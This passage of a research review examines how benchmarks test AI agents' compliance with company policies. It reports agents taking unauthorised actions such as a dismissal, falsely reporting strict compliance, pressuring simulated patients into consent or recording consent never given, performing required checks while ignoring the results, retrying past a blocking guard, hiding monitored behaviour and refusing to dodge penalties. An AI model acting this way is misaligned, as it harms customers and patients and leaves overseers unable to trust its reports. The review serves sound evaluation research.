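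Across 30 combinations of model and agent software, those that read more of the policy tended to pass more tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Reading more may not have caused the success, because a more capable model could both read more and reason better.

Removing parts of the handbook comes closer to testing validity under intervention. When Chen and colleagues removed the instructions for each type of work, GPT-5.5's pass rate on insurer reviews fell from 32.0% to 17.3%. On the clinic tasks, the agent did better without both the instructions and the medical library than without only one of them. When it still had one, it kept verifying details and refused to submit the request if it was uncertain, but when it had neither, it submitted the request and the benchmark accepted it. A near-miss audit would count those runs as successes without the checks.

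Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, apply a stricter standard that requires an agent to have evidence about the right record before it acts. If an agent is about to refund one charge, looking up a different charge for the same amount does not count. Ten combinations of model and software judged a proposed action correctly in 78% to 98% of cases when they only had to give a verdict, but succeeded in 31% to 61% when they had to investigate and then carry out a single action themselves. Once an agent had the required evidence, it usually carried out a single action correctly.

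That last finding supports penalising missing checks, at least for short tasks. However, the scoring counts a correct action taken without evidence as a failure, so the low success rates combine near-misses with real mistakes and can't show how often one leads to the other.

Longer tasks provide counterexamples. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) gave agents office work governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. In one task, a manager had to approve any expense over $5,000, and a junior analyst had approved their own expense of $7,500. Claude Opus 4.8 found the approval and looked up five user profiles to find out who had posted it, but then confused the analyst with the finance controller and cleared the expense. In another task, only two named people could authorise a dismissal, and the order came from somebody else. GPT-5.5 searched for written authorisation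 from either of the two, found none, and went ahead with the dismissal.

Both agents had fetched every fact they needed, so an audit of look-ups would have found nothing missing. Panavas and colleagues also describe a skipped check that did lead to a violation. A handbook required laboratory results less than six months old, and the result on file was one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash never opened the result, sent the request to the insurer, and reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. These examples come from failed runs, with no count of how often each pattern occurred. They show that fetching the facts doesn't guarantee compliance, but not how strongly the two are related.

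### Making the check and ignoring the answer

Missing checks are easy to penalise in training, but an agent can avoid the penalty by making the required call before every action, even if it ignores the answer.

Suppose an airline's agent handles 1,000 cancellation requests, of which 2% are ineligible. It looks up the booking date in 850 cases and always acts on what it finds. In the other 150 it takes the customer's word, which leads to about 3 wrongful cancellations and 147 near-misses. After training with a penalty on near-misses, the agent looks up the date every time but cancels anyway for one in five ineligible requests. Near-misses fall to zero, but wrongful cancellations rise to about 4.

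An agent can also meet a required check by influencing the answer. In the enrolment tasks in *χ-Bench*, the agent must get a simulated patient's consent before assessing them. Chen and colleagues found 337 failed runs in which a patient had refused and the agent kept reframing the programme until the patient said yes. In other runs, the agent recorded consent the patient had never given. A test for whether the consent field is filled in would pass all these runs, so the benchmark also has a language model grade the conversation.

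Lin and colleagues require that evidence concern the right record, so an agent can't meet the requirement by looking up something irrelevant. This doesn't establish that the agent used the evidence. A developer can test whether it did by replaying the conversation with a different answer to the look-up. If the booking date changes from this morning to last week and the agent still cancels, the look-up had no effect on its decision. Lin and colleagues ran experiments of this general kind and found that agents sometimes retrieved relevant information and then acted even though the decisive fact was missing.

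Guards that give advice have a similar weakness. PolicyGuide blocks the first unauthorised change after each customer message and explains what is missing, but lets the agent try again. Kang and colleagues forced agents to repeat the blocked change up to ten times without doing the missing step, and PolicyGuide let every retry through. This design lets an agent recover from a mistaken block, but an agent trained to finish tasks quickly could learn to submit every change twice. Penalising an agent during training for a monitor's warnings can also teach it to hide the behaviour that triggers them.

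An agent can also avoid every near-miss by refusing to act. In some of Lin and colleagues' tasks, an agent therefore fails if it refuses before investigating, even when refusing is the right decision. The ten combinations passed 34% to 73% of these tasks.
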